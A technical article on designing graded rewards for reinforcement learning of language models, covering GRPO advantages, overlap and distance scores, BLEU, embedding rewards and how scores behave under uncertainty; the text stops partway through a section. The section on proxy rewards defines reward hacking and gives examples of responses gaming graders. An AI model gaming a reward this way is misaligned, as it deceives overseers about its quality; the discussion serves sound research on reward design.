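# Graded rewards for language models: designing, scaling and stress-testing scores when no exact answer exists

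## How a score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it late in training, after the model has learned to write fluently by predicting the next word in a large body of text. The model writes answers to prompts, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) so that it produces answers like the higher-scoring ones more often.

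Grading is simplest when an answer is either right or wrong. A program can compare the result of a maths problem with an answer key or check whether code passes its tests. Training a model on these results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit it with substantial gains in mathematics and programming. But a caption, a time span in a video, a medical explanation or a numerical estimate can be better or worse without matching a key. For many tasks like these, developers use graded rewards, also called soft rewards, which give partial credit to partly good answers.

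### From prompt to update

A training step starts with a prompt, and the policy writes several responses to it. The policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses. The responses differ because the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from its probabilities. Each response is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The grader gives each rollout a number, its reward. The training program then converts the rewards into advantages. The sign of an advantage sets whether its rollout should become more or less likely, and the size sets how strongly. The optimiser changes the model's parameters accordingly, and the updated policy writes the rollouts for the next step.

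For a prompt $x$ with $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$, the parameters move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

in the simplified form that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use. Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to rollout $y_i$, and $A_i$ for that rollout's advantage. The gradient term points towards parameter settings under which the policy would write $y_i$ more often. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and an advantage of zero leaves the rollout without influence. Working versions add limits on how far the policy may move, but the score enters through $A_i$ alone.

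The optimiser receives only a number from the grader, so the grader can be anything that produces one, such as a string comparison, a person or another language model. When one reward covers a whole response, every token receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a bad step in a high-scoring answer along with the good ones.

The simplest reward is exact match. Given a reference answer $y^*$, a known good answer to the prompt, it is

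$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \equiv y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the equivalence sign, as Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, note, may allow for differences of formatting.

A reward of 1 means little by itself. It is good news on a problem that the policy usually gets wrong and no news on one that it always gets right. Training methods therefore compare each reward with a baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, commonly trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which saves that expense by comparing the rollouts in a group with one another:

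$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

Group standardisation subtracts the group's mean, $\bar{r}$, from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. In the original GRPO experiment, the policy wrote 64 responses to each question, and training on about 144,000 questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The rewards came from a trained reward model, not an answer key. GRPO has since become closely associated with right-or-wrong marks, but the formula does not require them.

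*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that keeps the subtraction and drops the division:

$$A_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G).$$

Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. It also removes a separate division by response length. The subtraction is uncontroversial. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that it amounts to comparing each rollout with the average of the others in its group of $G$, up to a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$.

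### Where exact match runs out

Exact match assumes that only one answer, however it is written, deserves full credit. Even in mathematics, this is hard to apply. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the answer key for a probability problem gave 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but a rule-based checker marked it wrong. Across 500 problems, that checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives another equivalent pair, 0.5π and 90°, and *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports trouble with answers that consist of several number tuples.

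Programmers can write further rules for cases like these, because two expressions are either equal or not. Two good captions of one photograph, however, may share almost no words and describe different details, so a checker that uses one as its answer key will give the other no credit. Creative writing and open-ended questions, which Yang and colleagues list among the tasks with several valid outcomes, have the same problem, and normalising the text does not solve it.

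Some questions have a reference answer, but a response can be close to it without matching exactly. *OneThinker* (2025) presents a single model that answers questions about images and videos, captions them and locates events in time. Suppose a clip shows a cyclist falling between second 10 and second 20. Exact match gives 0 both to "10 to 19", which is nearly perfect, and to "30 to 40", which misses the fall altogether. It also gives the same score to a numerical estimate that is off by 1% as to one that is off by a factor of ten. A tolerance helps a little, but it only moves the point at which the score drops from full credit to zero.

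A prompt can also set several requirements at once. In an example from Dash and colleagues, the response must consist of exactly three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements scores 0 under an all-or-nothing rule, but 2/3 if the grader averages over the requirements, as it would with a rubric (a list of criteria written for the prompt). All-or-nothing grading gets harsher as the list grows. If a policy meets each of ten independent requirements 80% of the time, it meets all ten in only about 11% of its responses. Averaging gives partial credit for near misses, but Dash and colleagues point out that this rewards incomplete responses even when the user has no use for them.

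### Four rollouts, three sets of rewards

Take the cyclist clip again and let the policy write four responses. If one of them gives the span exactly and three do not, exact match pays 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, give the general rule for binary rewards. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, correct rollouts get $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and incorrect ones $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so a success counts for more the rarer it is. (These figures use the standard deviation with $G$ in its denominator. A program that uses $G-1$ instead would get 1.5 and −0.5.)

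Now suppose that none of the four responses matches the reference answer: "10 to 13", "19 to 20", "30 to 40" and "12 to 14". Exact match gives each a reward of 0. Every reward then equals the mean, so the numerator in the GRPO formula is zero for every response, and so is the standard deviation in the denominator. Software has to avoid dividing zero by zero, either by setting the advantages to zero, as in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), or by adding a small constant to the denominator, as in *AgentMath* (2025). Either way, the rewards produce no update to the policy.

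A graded reward gives the same four failures different scores. If the reward is the time covered by both the response and the reference, divided by the time covered by either, the four responses earn 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.2.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Centring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
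| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.112 | 1.34, −0.45, −1.34, 0.45 | 0.15, −0.05, −0.15, 0.05 |

The update now favours "10 to 13" and "12 to 14" over the other two. The second response, "19 to 20", overlaps the event, but its advantage is negative because each response is compared with the rest of its group, not with a fixed standard, and it scores below the group's average. The best response, "10 to 13", leaves out 70% of the fall, yet its advantage under GRPO is 1.34, not far below the 1.73 that a perfect answer got in the first group. With centring only, the two advantages are 0.15 and 0.75, so the large gap between them remains.

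How much does the all-zero case matter in practice? Quite a lot, on the available figures. Bay and Yearick call a group whose rewards are all equal a silent group. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, a group of $G$ binary rewards is silent with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

A policy that finds the exact span one time in twenty will therefore miss on all four of its responses about 81% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems, using success rates that a small open model had recorded over 64 attempts at each. With groups of four, 59% of the prompts would give no signal, and with groups of eight, 44%. These shares are calculated from one fixed model's success rates, but a similar share has been recorded in real training. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a GRPO run with sixteen responses per prompt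 in which 234 of 600 prompt draws (39%) had uniform rewards.

Another remedy, DAPO, keeps the binary reward, discards silent groups and samples again until it has enough mixed ones. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which used a toy policy with a single parameter for each prompt, this improved performance on the hardest prompts fastest but took 3.5 times as much sampling. Resampling cannot help with a prompt that the policy never answers correctly, and 4.0% of Big-Math prompts had no successes in 64 attempts. Another 7.2% had no failures. Groups in which every answer is correct are also silent, and a graded reward separates those answers only if it measures something besides correctness. The percentages above are therefore an upper limit on what grading incorrect answers can recover.

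### Scoring, scaling and what the score omits

When rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, someone has to decide what earns 0.3 and what earns 0.1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends overlap measures for sets and regions and credit for the working in mathematics, so that two wrong attempts can receive different scores. The difference helps only if the better attempt scores higher. If the grader in the example had swapped the scores of the first and third responses, the policy would have moved just as strongly towards "30 to 40" instead. When every answer in a group is wrong, exact match with a sound checker gives no training signal, but a graded reward can still train the policy towards a worse answer.

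Deciding how large the rewards are is separate from deciding how to rank the answers. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction, in which the source of the reward defines the score, while the optimiser determines how scores become advantages and how far the policy moves. Suppose that one training run mixes captions, whose scores all fall between 0.6 and 0.7, with time spans, whose scores run from 0 to 1. If the scores are only centred, the time spans will produce much larger advantages, whether or not anyone meant them to count for more. Scale calibration means adjusting rewards from different tasks or components so that their sizes are comparable. In machine learning, "calibration" also commonly refers to probability calibration, which is the match between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated in this sense, the answers it gives with 80%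 confidence are correct about 80% of the time. A run can have well-matched reward scales and still produce a badly overconfident model.

Training optimises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the intended quality but doesn't fully measure it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates the reward that the designer intends from the reward that the checker emits, and observes that work on verifiable rewards often treats the proxy as exact. Exact match is also a proxy, because it checks only the final answer and gives a response that reaches the right number through flawed reasoning the same 1 as a sound derivation. Wen and colleagues argue that training still favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does and the group of sampled responses is large enough for stable averages. That seems right as far as it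 goes. Leaving a quality out of the score does little harm while that quality stays correlated with what the score measures, but for any graded reward it is an open question whether the correlation holds once a policy is trained to raise the score.

When they come apart, the result is reward hacking: raising the proxy reward while the intended quality stays flat or falls. No intention to cheat is necessary, since the update simply follows the number. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the possibility precise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

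$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two, though the owner would prefer the reverse. If it gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no such reversal exists. So a proxy can leave something out without being hackable. But across all stochastic policies, and leaving aside constant rewards, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. This test is strict because a single reversed pair is enough to fail it, even if training would never reach either policy.

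*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more strictly, as the optimised policy earning less true reward than the base policy it started from. Under that definition, a model that improves for a while and then loses half its gains has not hacked anything, even if its proxy reward climbed throughout. A looser definition that counts this decline as hacking is more useful for monitoring a training run, since the decline begins well before quality falls below its starting level. Quality can also fall without the proxy rising. *What Broke & Why* reports a graded reward that held at 0.50 while accuracy fell, so the reward curve alone would not have revealed the decline.

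## Scoring an answer by its overlap with or distance from a reference

The score for the cyclist clip took a little arithmetic on two time spans. Many graded rewards are similar, in that a program compares the response with a reference answer and returns a number, without a judge. The formula determines which mistakes lower the score, and every formula gives the same score to some very different answers.

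### Spans, boxes and points

The measure in the cyclist example is intersection over union, or IoU. For two time spans or two regions $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where the bars stand for length or area. Take a box 100 pixels on each side and shift it 10 pixels to the right and 10 down. The old and new boxes share 8,100 pixels and together cover 11,900, so the IoU is 0.68. Most people would call that a good answer, yet it loses almost a third of the reward. Size matters too. Placing a two-second event one second late gives 0.33, while the same slip on a one-minute event gives 0.97.

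IoU gives no credit to a span that is close to the reference but doesn't overlap it. If the fall lasts from second 10 to second 20, "21 to 31" and "300 to 310" both earn 0, so a group in which every response misses the event provides no more training signal than it would under exact match. Partial overlaps can also earn the same score when they differ in usefulness: "10 to 15" and "15 to 20" each earn 0.5, though only the first shows how the fall began. When a model's estimate of the time is uncertain, it can also raise its score by adjusting the width of its span.

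A reward based on distance can still separate answers that do not overlap the reference. One common choice is a Gaussian kernel,

$$\mathcal{G}(d) = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 at distance zero and falls smoothly towards 0. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast. With $\sigma = 50$, a point 25 units from its target earns 0.88, one 50 units away earns 0.61 and one 100 units away earns 0.14. A width that suits one case can be wrong for another, because 50 units off may still be on a bus but well outside a face. The slope also runs out eventually. With $\sigma = 1$ and times in seconds, an answer four seconds late earns 0.0003, which is hardly better than one forty seconds late.

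### Numbers, sets, transcripts and programs

For numerical estimates, mean relative accuracy checks the answer against several tolerances and averages the results. The usual version has ten tolerances $\tau$, from 5% to 50% in steps of five points:

$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\tau} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{|y|} < \tau\right].$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the estimate, $y$ is the true value, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the true value is 100, an estimate of 88 is off by 12%, so it passes the eight tolerances from 15% upwards and earns 0.8. An estimate of 99 earns 1 and an estimate of 1,000 earns 0, whereas exact match would give both 0. But the score can't distinguish between estimates within 5% of the true value, which all earn 1, or between those more than 50% off, which all earn 0. It also favors underestimates. An estimate of 62 earns 0.3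 and an estimate of 161 earns 0, although both are off by a factor of about 1.6.

Other answers are lists, such as the objects in a picture or the sources for a claim. F1 balances precision, the share of the response's items that are in the reference, against recall, the share of the reference's items that the response found. It simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

If a response has four items and two of them are among the reference's three, its F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. Its IoU is 0.4. F1 is never lower than IoU for any pair of sets, and the two always rank answers in the same order. *GenProve* (2026) uses F1 to train a model that attaches sources to each sentence it writes. Each source entry lists a document, a sentence in it, and whether the answer quotes, compresses or infers from that sentence. A separate reward covers the answer's wording, because a model could otherwise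 cite the right passages and misreport them.

F1 becomes a text metric when it is computed over words instead of list items. Developers have used this version to grade short answers, including those of search agents. Word order does not affect the score and every word counts equally, so "The fracture is present" and "the fracture is not present" score 0.89 against each other.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) uses word-level F1 without a reference answer. A small language model reads the response and guesses the instruction behind it, and the reward is the F1 between the guess and the real instruction. An off-topic response should lead to a wrong guess and a low score. In one of the paper's examples, the answer "pandas" to a question about the animal that symbolises the U.S. could lead the model to guess a question about China. But if every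 word is counted, "the animal that symbolizes China" still scores 0.73 against "the animal that symbolizes the U.S.", because the two phrases differ mainly in the country they name.

The method still did better than asking the same small models for a mark out of ten. With GRPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter grader, the average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 with backward inference and to 63.5 with direct marking. The headline improvement of 79.6% in picking the best of four responses needs careful reading, because backward inference reached 34.5% accuracy, random choice gets 25%, and many of the small models did worse than chance when marking directly. An obvious way to cheat is to repeat the instruction inside the response. When Wang and colleagues planted paraphrased instructions in bad responses, the accuracy of backward inference fell but stayed above that of direct marking.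 They left defences to future work.

For transcripts, and for reading text in images, the standard measure is word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Word error rate is $\text{WER} = (S + D + I)/N$, where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words an editor would have to substitute, delete or insert to turn the response into the reference, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. A lower rate is better, and it can exceed 1, so a common reward is $1 - \text{WER}$ with a floor at 0. If a receipt reads "total due 145 euros", then "total due 154 euros" and "totals due 145 euros" both earn 0.75, although only the first gets the amount wrong.

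For programs, the reference is a set of inputs with their expected outputs. The graded reward is the fraction of unit tests the program passes, $r = k/n$ for $k$ passes in $n$ tests. This reward depends heavily on the choice of tests. If seven of ten tests for a prime-number checker use numbers that are not prime, a program that always answers "no" earns 0.7. The reward can also be too low, since an otherwise correct program that can't run because of one typo earns 0.

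### OneThinker's rewards, task by task

*OneThinker* shows what happens when developers use many of these measures in one training run. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, writes its reasoning first and then an answer, which for visual tasks follows a fixed format so that a program can read off the coordinates and times. The total reward is an accuracy term plus a format term. The accuracy term changes with the task:

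| Task | Accuracy reward | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, maths, exact numbers | Equivalence to the reference | 1 |
| Numerical estimates | Mean relative accuracy | 1 |
| Reading text in images | Based on word error rate | 1 |
| Open questions and captions | Similarity score from POLAR-7B, a learned reward model | Set by the reward model |
| Finding an event in time | IoU of time spans | 1 |
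| Finding an object in an image | IoU of boxes | 1 |
| Finding an event in time and space | IoU of time spans + mean IoU of boxes | 2 |
| Tracking an object | Mean IoU of boxes over all frames | 1 |
| Outlining an object in an image | IoU of boxes + two Gaussian terms for points | 3 |
| Outlining an object in a video | The same three terms + a Gaussian term for the chosen frame | 4 |

The maximum reward differs between tasks because some tasks add up several terms instead of averaging them. An improvement of a tenth of the maximum adds 0.1 to the reward in tracking and 0.4 in video outlining. *OneThinker* compensates with its own scaling method, EMA-GRPO, which divides each task's advantages by a running estimate of the spread of that task's rewards.

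Adding terms also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. A response that gets the time span almost right (0.9) and the boxes almost entirely wrong (0.1) earns the same total of 1.0 as one that is half right on both. Averaging over frames has a similar effect in tracking. A track that is perfect until it loses the object halfway through scores the same as one that is half right in every frame.

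The outlining rewards measure their goal less directly than the others do. The model gives a box, three points on the object and three points off it, and a separate program, SAM2, turns these into an outline. Running SAM2 on every video rollout would have taken too long, so *OneThinker* scores the boxes and points instead of the outlines. A commercial model, Seed1.5-VL, supplied the reference points. Another point on the same object might work just as well for SAM2, but it scores lower if it is far from the reference point.

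Reinforcement learning brought large gains on some of these tasks. The full model's average IoU for time spans was 49.7 out of 100, up from 31.8 for a version trained only to imitate worked examples, and its average overlap in tracking rose from 48.1 to 73.0. Outlining improved only from 62.8 to 64.2. This may be because its reward is indirect, but finding objects in images, which has a direct reward, also rose by 1.4 points, from a much higher start. None of the comparison runs used exact match for these visual tasks, so the gains don't show how much partial credit contributed. An average IoU can also make a model's answers seem more accurate than they are. On Charades, a set of videos of household activities, the model averaged 59.9, but only 45.3% of its spans scored 70 or higher.

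### Counting shared phrases

Free text has no coordinates, so the oldest automatic measures count shared words and phrases. BLEU, which researchers designed for machine translation, compares n-grams, meaning runs of $n$ consecutive words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right).$$

$p_n$ is the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated phrase counts only as often as the reference contains it, so writing "the the the" does not help. Precision alone would favour very short responses, so the brevity penalty BP lowers the score when the response length $c$ is below the reference length $r$.

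ROUGE is its counterpart from summarisation and mainly measures recall. ROUGE-n is the share of the reference's n-grams that the response contains. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the response gives precision.

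Let the reference caption be "the cyclist falls on the wet road". The ROUGE-L column combines recall and precision into an F1:

| Response | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| the cyclist falls on the road | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| the cyclist falls on the dry road | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| a biker crashes on the slick street | 0 | 0.29 |

The only faithful paraphrase comes last, far behind a caption that gets the road wrong. (Its BLEU is zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference. Many programs smooth the formula so that such cases get a small positive score.)

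Researchers trained models on these scores long before chatbots. In translation, the MIXER algorithm of Ranzato and colleagues optimised BLEU directly, and other groups used policy-gradient methods. Summarisation researchers optimised ROUGE in the same way. But training was often unstable and the text got worse, and studies in several fields found that BLEU correlated poorly with human judgement.

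### BLEU as a reward for chatbots

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried BLEU again with modern models and got a better result than this history would suggest. They took 889 pairs of chatbot responses for which a user had picked the better one, and had several strong language models write reference answers. With five references, BLEU scored the user's choice higher in 74.2% of the pairs. Picking the longer response agreed with users 65.1% of the time. A learned reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed with users 76.7% of the time, and one with 27 billion did so either 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

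BLEU's agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, but references from a half-billion-parameter model gave only 60.9%, below the length rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the responses, and using them lowered agreement to 69.5%.

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from an open instruction dataset that included a reference answer to each. They ran the untrained policy on all of them and kept the 5,000 prompts on which its BLEU was lowest. They then trained the policy with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward and eight rollouts per prompt. Other runs replaced BLEU with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, or replaced GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the reference answers word by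 word. The table gives averages over four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Model | Start | Imitation, one pass | Imitation, 1,250 steps | GRPO, reward model | GRPO, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU comes close to the reward model on two of the three models and trails it by 2.4 points on the smallest, though it takes under a millisecond to compute, about 48 times faster than the reward model. A random reward raised the 7B model only to 35.3, so the gain did not come from GRPO alone. Imitation needs the same reference answers as BLEU, and it beat BLEU on both Qwen models when it ran for as many steps as GRPO. Chang and colleagues rightly warn that no comparison between such different methods is exactly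 fair. Still, for someone who already has good references, imitation is simpler and works about as well.

Benchmarks with a model as judge might miss the same flaws as BLEU, so two people also compared 120 pairs of responses from the 7B models without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as the reward-model version's in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour. The two raters agreed only moderately with each other, and both were co-authors of the paper, though they had not set up the task. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the BLEU-trained model did not collapse into copying phrases, but it is too weak to establish that the two models are equally good. An automatic check of facts against web searches was more favourable to the BLEU-trained model, scoring it above the reward-model version on two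 sets of questions that call for long answers (89.0 against 87.0 and 54.2 against 50.5) and level with it on a third.

BLEU only counts shared phrases, but it can work as a reward without measuring quality accurately because GRPO uses it only to compare eight attempts at the same prompt. When a user asked for the world population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English, the better answer shared two headings and the figure 6.1 billion with the reference. It scored 0.18, and the worse answer scored 0.10. The policies were also base models with little or no training in following instructions, and the prompts were those on which they did worst. For example, the untrained 7B model answered a request for headlines with a question about fruit baskets and some Python code. When a model starts this poorly, almost any reward that moves it towards competent answers helps, and rewarding overlap with a good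 reference does this.

If this explanation is right, BLEU should do worse where the policy's answers are already decent, and the experiment on prompt difficulty is consistent with this. After training with BLEU on 1,000 prompts, the 7B model scored 45.3 when the prompts were the hardest ones, 40.7 when they were chosen at random and 33.4 when they were the easiest, which is below its score before training. Training with the reward model on the same hard prompts gave 44.1, so BLEU's parity with the reward model seems to depend on choosing hard prompts.

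A later experiment points the same way. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, trained the same two Qwen models on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and measured them on five benchmarks. BLEU came out well behind both imitation and a reward model:

| Model | Imitation | GRPO, reward model | GRPO, BLEU | GRPO, keywords and style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7 | 28.8 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
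| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3 | 37.3 | 31.6 | 39.8 |

The random choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement with *BLEUBERI*, although the references and benchmarks also differed. Even here, models trained with BLEU as the reward scored much higher than the starting models, which averaged 9.6 and 11.6.

The last column is a reward that counts fewer words and chooses them better. Before training, a language model lists the key points that an answer must cover and picks out keywords for each from the reference, about 15% of its text. During training, a program extracts the sequence of matched keywords $K_y^m$ from the response and $K_z^m$ from the reference for each of $M$ key points, and computes

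$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{len}\left(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\right)}{\max\left(\text{len}(K_z^m),\, \text{len}(K_y^m)\right)},$$

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. If the reference has "Yangtze, 2003, extinct" and the response has the same words with the first two swapped, the score is 2/3. Repeating keywords does not pay, because a longer sequence raises the denominator: the right three in the right order, with "extinct" four more times at the end, earn 3/7. The content score is then averaged with a style score from small programs that check features of the reference such as length and formatting. A response can still put every keyword in its place and say "not extinct".

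Some failures do not depend on how good the policy is. BLEU agreed poorly with users on mathematics, where two correct answers can look completely different, and the same should hold wherever a prompt has many good answers with little shared wording. On the creative part of one benchmark, however, the 7B model trained with BLEU scored 66.7, close to the 67.2 of the version trained with a reward model, even though creative writing should be such a case. Perhaps competence still mattered more than originality at that level. Unsuitable references caused a clearer failure. When Chang and colleagues used references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, training left the 7B model at 34.6, almost where it started. Those references averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512.

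### Comparing meanings instead of words

To give a paraphrase its due, a program can compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, make a related choice in training a model to write peer reviews. They reject BLEU because it misses technical nuance, and score each review with a reranker, a network that judges how relevant one text is to another.

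A single embedding for a long text blurs its details. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, therefore embed chest X-ray reports sentence by sentence. The order of findings in such a report carries no medical meaning, so they treat it as an unordered set and match each sentence to its nearest counterpart, with the distance $d(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \cos(u,v))$. The Chamfer distance averages the nearest distances in each direction:

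$$D_{\text{Chamfer}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\hat{e}} \min_{e} d(\hat{e}, e) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e} \min_{\hat{e}} d(\hat{e}, e)\right),$$

where $\hat{e}$ runs over the $n$ sentences of the response and $e$ over the $m$ of the reference. The Hausdorff distance takes the single worst of all these nearest distances instead. The reward for each section of the report is 1 minus the distance. Consider a response that matches both sentences of the reference closely, at a distance of 0.05 each, and adds a stray third sentence at 0.35. Chamfer gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.15 + 0.05) = 0.10$ and a reward of 0.90. Hausdorff gives 0.35 and a reward of 0.65, so an invented finding costs much more.

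Gulluk and colleagues trained three small vision-language models with GRPO after an initial imitation stage. They measured the results with RadGraph F1, which compares the medical findings and relations in two reports. On MIMIC-CXR, one of two collections of reports, the Hausdorff reward raised the average RadGraph F1 from 0.202 to 0.219, while exact match lowered it to 0.172. If exact match had provided no signal, the score should have stayed the same, as it did with a reward for format alone. Exact match may have occasionally rewarded stock phrases.

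Sentence embeddings can mistake opposite findings for similar ones, since "there is a pneumothorax" and "there is no pneumothorax" share a topic and nearly all their words. Similarity can also rise without a matching gain in medical content. On the other collection, ReXGradient, the Chamfer reward raised the smallest model's BERTScore, a similarity measure that also relies on embeddings, from 0.339 to 0.367, but its RadGraph F1 fell from 0.247 to 0.224. Agreement on which conditions the report mentions, measured by CheXbert, still rose from 0.705 to 0.734. The Hausdorff reward left the same model's BERTScore unchanged and raised its RadGraph F1 to 0.258.

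## What a scoring rule pays for when the model is unsure

The policy has to answer without seeing the reference, and the evidence in a prompt often fits several answers. Suppose that, across many prompts with similar evidence, the correct answer turns out to be $y$ in a share $p(y)$ of cases. If $S(a,y)$ is the score of answer $a$ when $y$ is correct, then $a$ earns on average

$$\bar{S}(a) = \sum_y p(y)\,S(a,y).$$

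Over many updates, training pushes the policy towards the answer with the highest expected score, $\bar{S}(a)$. Under exact match, $\bar{S}(a)$ equals $p(a)$, so the best answer is the most likely one. Under a graded reward, the best answer can be a different one, even one that has no chance of being right.

### Estimates of a number

Say a garage asks how many days a spare part will take to arrive. Based on similar orders, it will take 10 days (probability 0.4), 20 days (0.25) or 60 days (0.35).

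| Answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Chance of being within 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 900 | 20 | 40% |
| 20 days | 600 | 18 | 25% |
| 30 days | 500 | 21 | 0% |

Squared error rewards answering with the mean. If $\mu$ is the mean of the possible values $Y$, the average squared error of an answer $a$ is $(a-\mu)^2 + \text{Var}(Y)$, which is lowest at $a = \mu$. Here the mean is 30 days, although no delivery ever takes that long. Absolute error rewards answering with the median, because raising the answer by a day adds a day of error if the part has already arrived and removes a day if it hasn't, and these effects balance where half the probability lies on each side. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) gives both results in a more general form. A narrow tolerance band rewards answering where the values are densest,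 which is around 10 days. In this example, the best answer under mean relative accuracy is also close to that, slightly above 10, and an answer of 30 scores zero in all three cases.

Each of these answers has a use. A garage that rents replacement cars for a hundred customers should budget with the mean, while one that wants to quote a typical wait should use the median. A problem arises when the question doesn't specify which is wanted but the reward favors one anyway. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) recommends telling forecasters the scoring function in advance or naming the quantity they should report. For a training set, that means writing prompts that ask for the quantity the reward favors.

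### Spans of time

Suppose an event in a video lies at seconds 0–10 (probability 0.4), 5–15 (0.3) or 10–20 (0.3). The answer "0 to 15" has an IoU (the overlap divided by the total time the two spans cover together) of 2/3 with each of the first two spans and 1/4 with the last. Its expected score is 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/4, or about 0.54.

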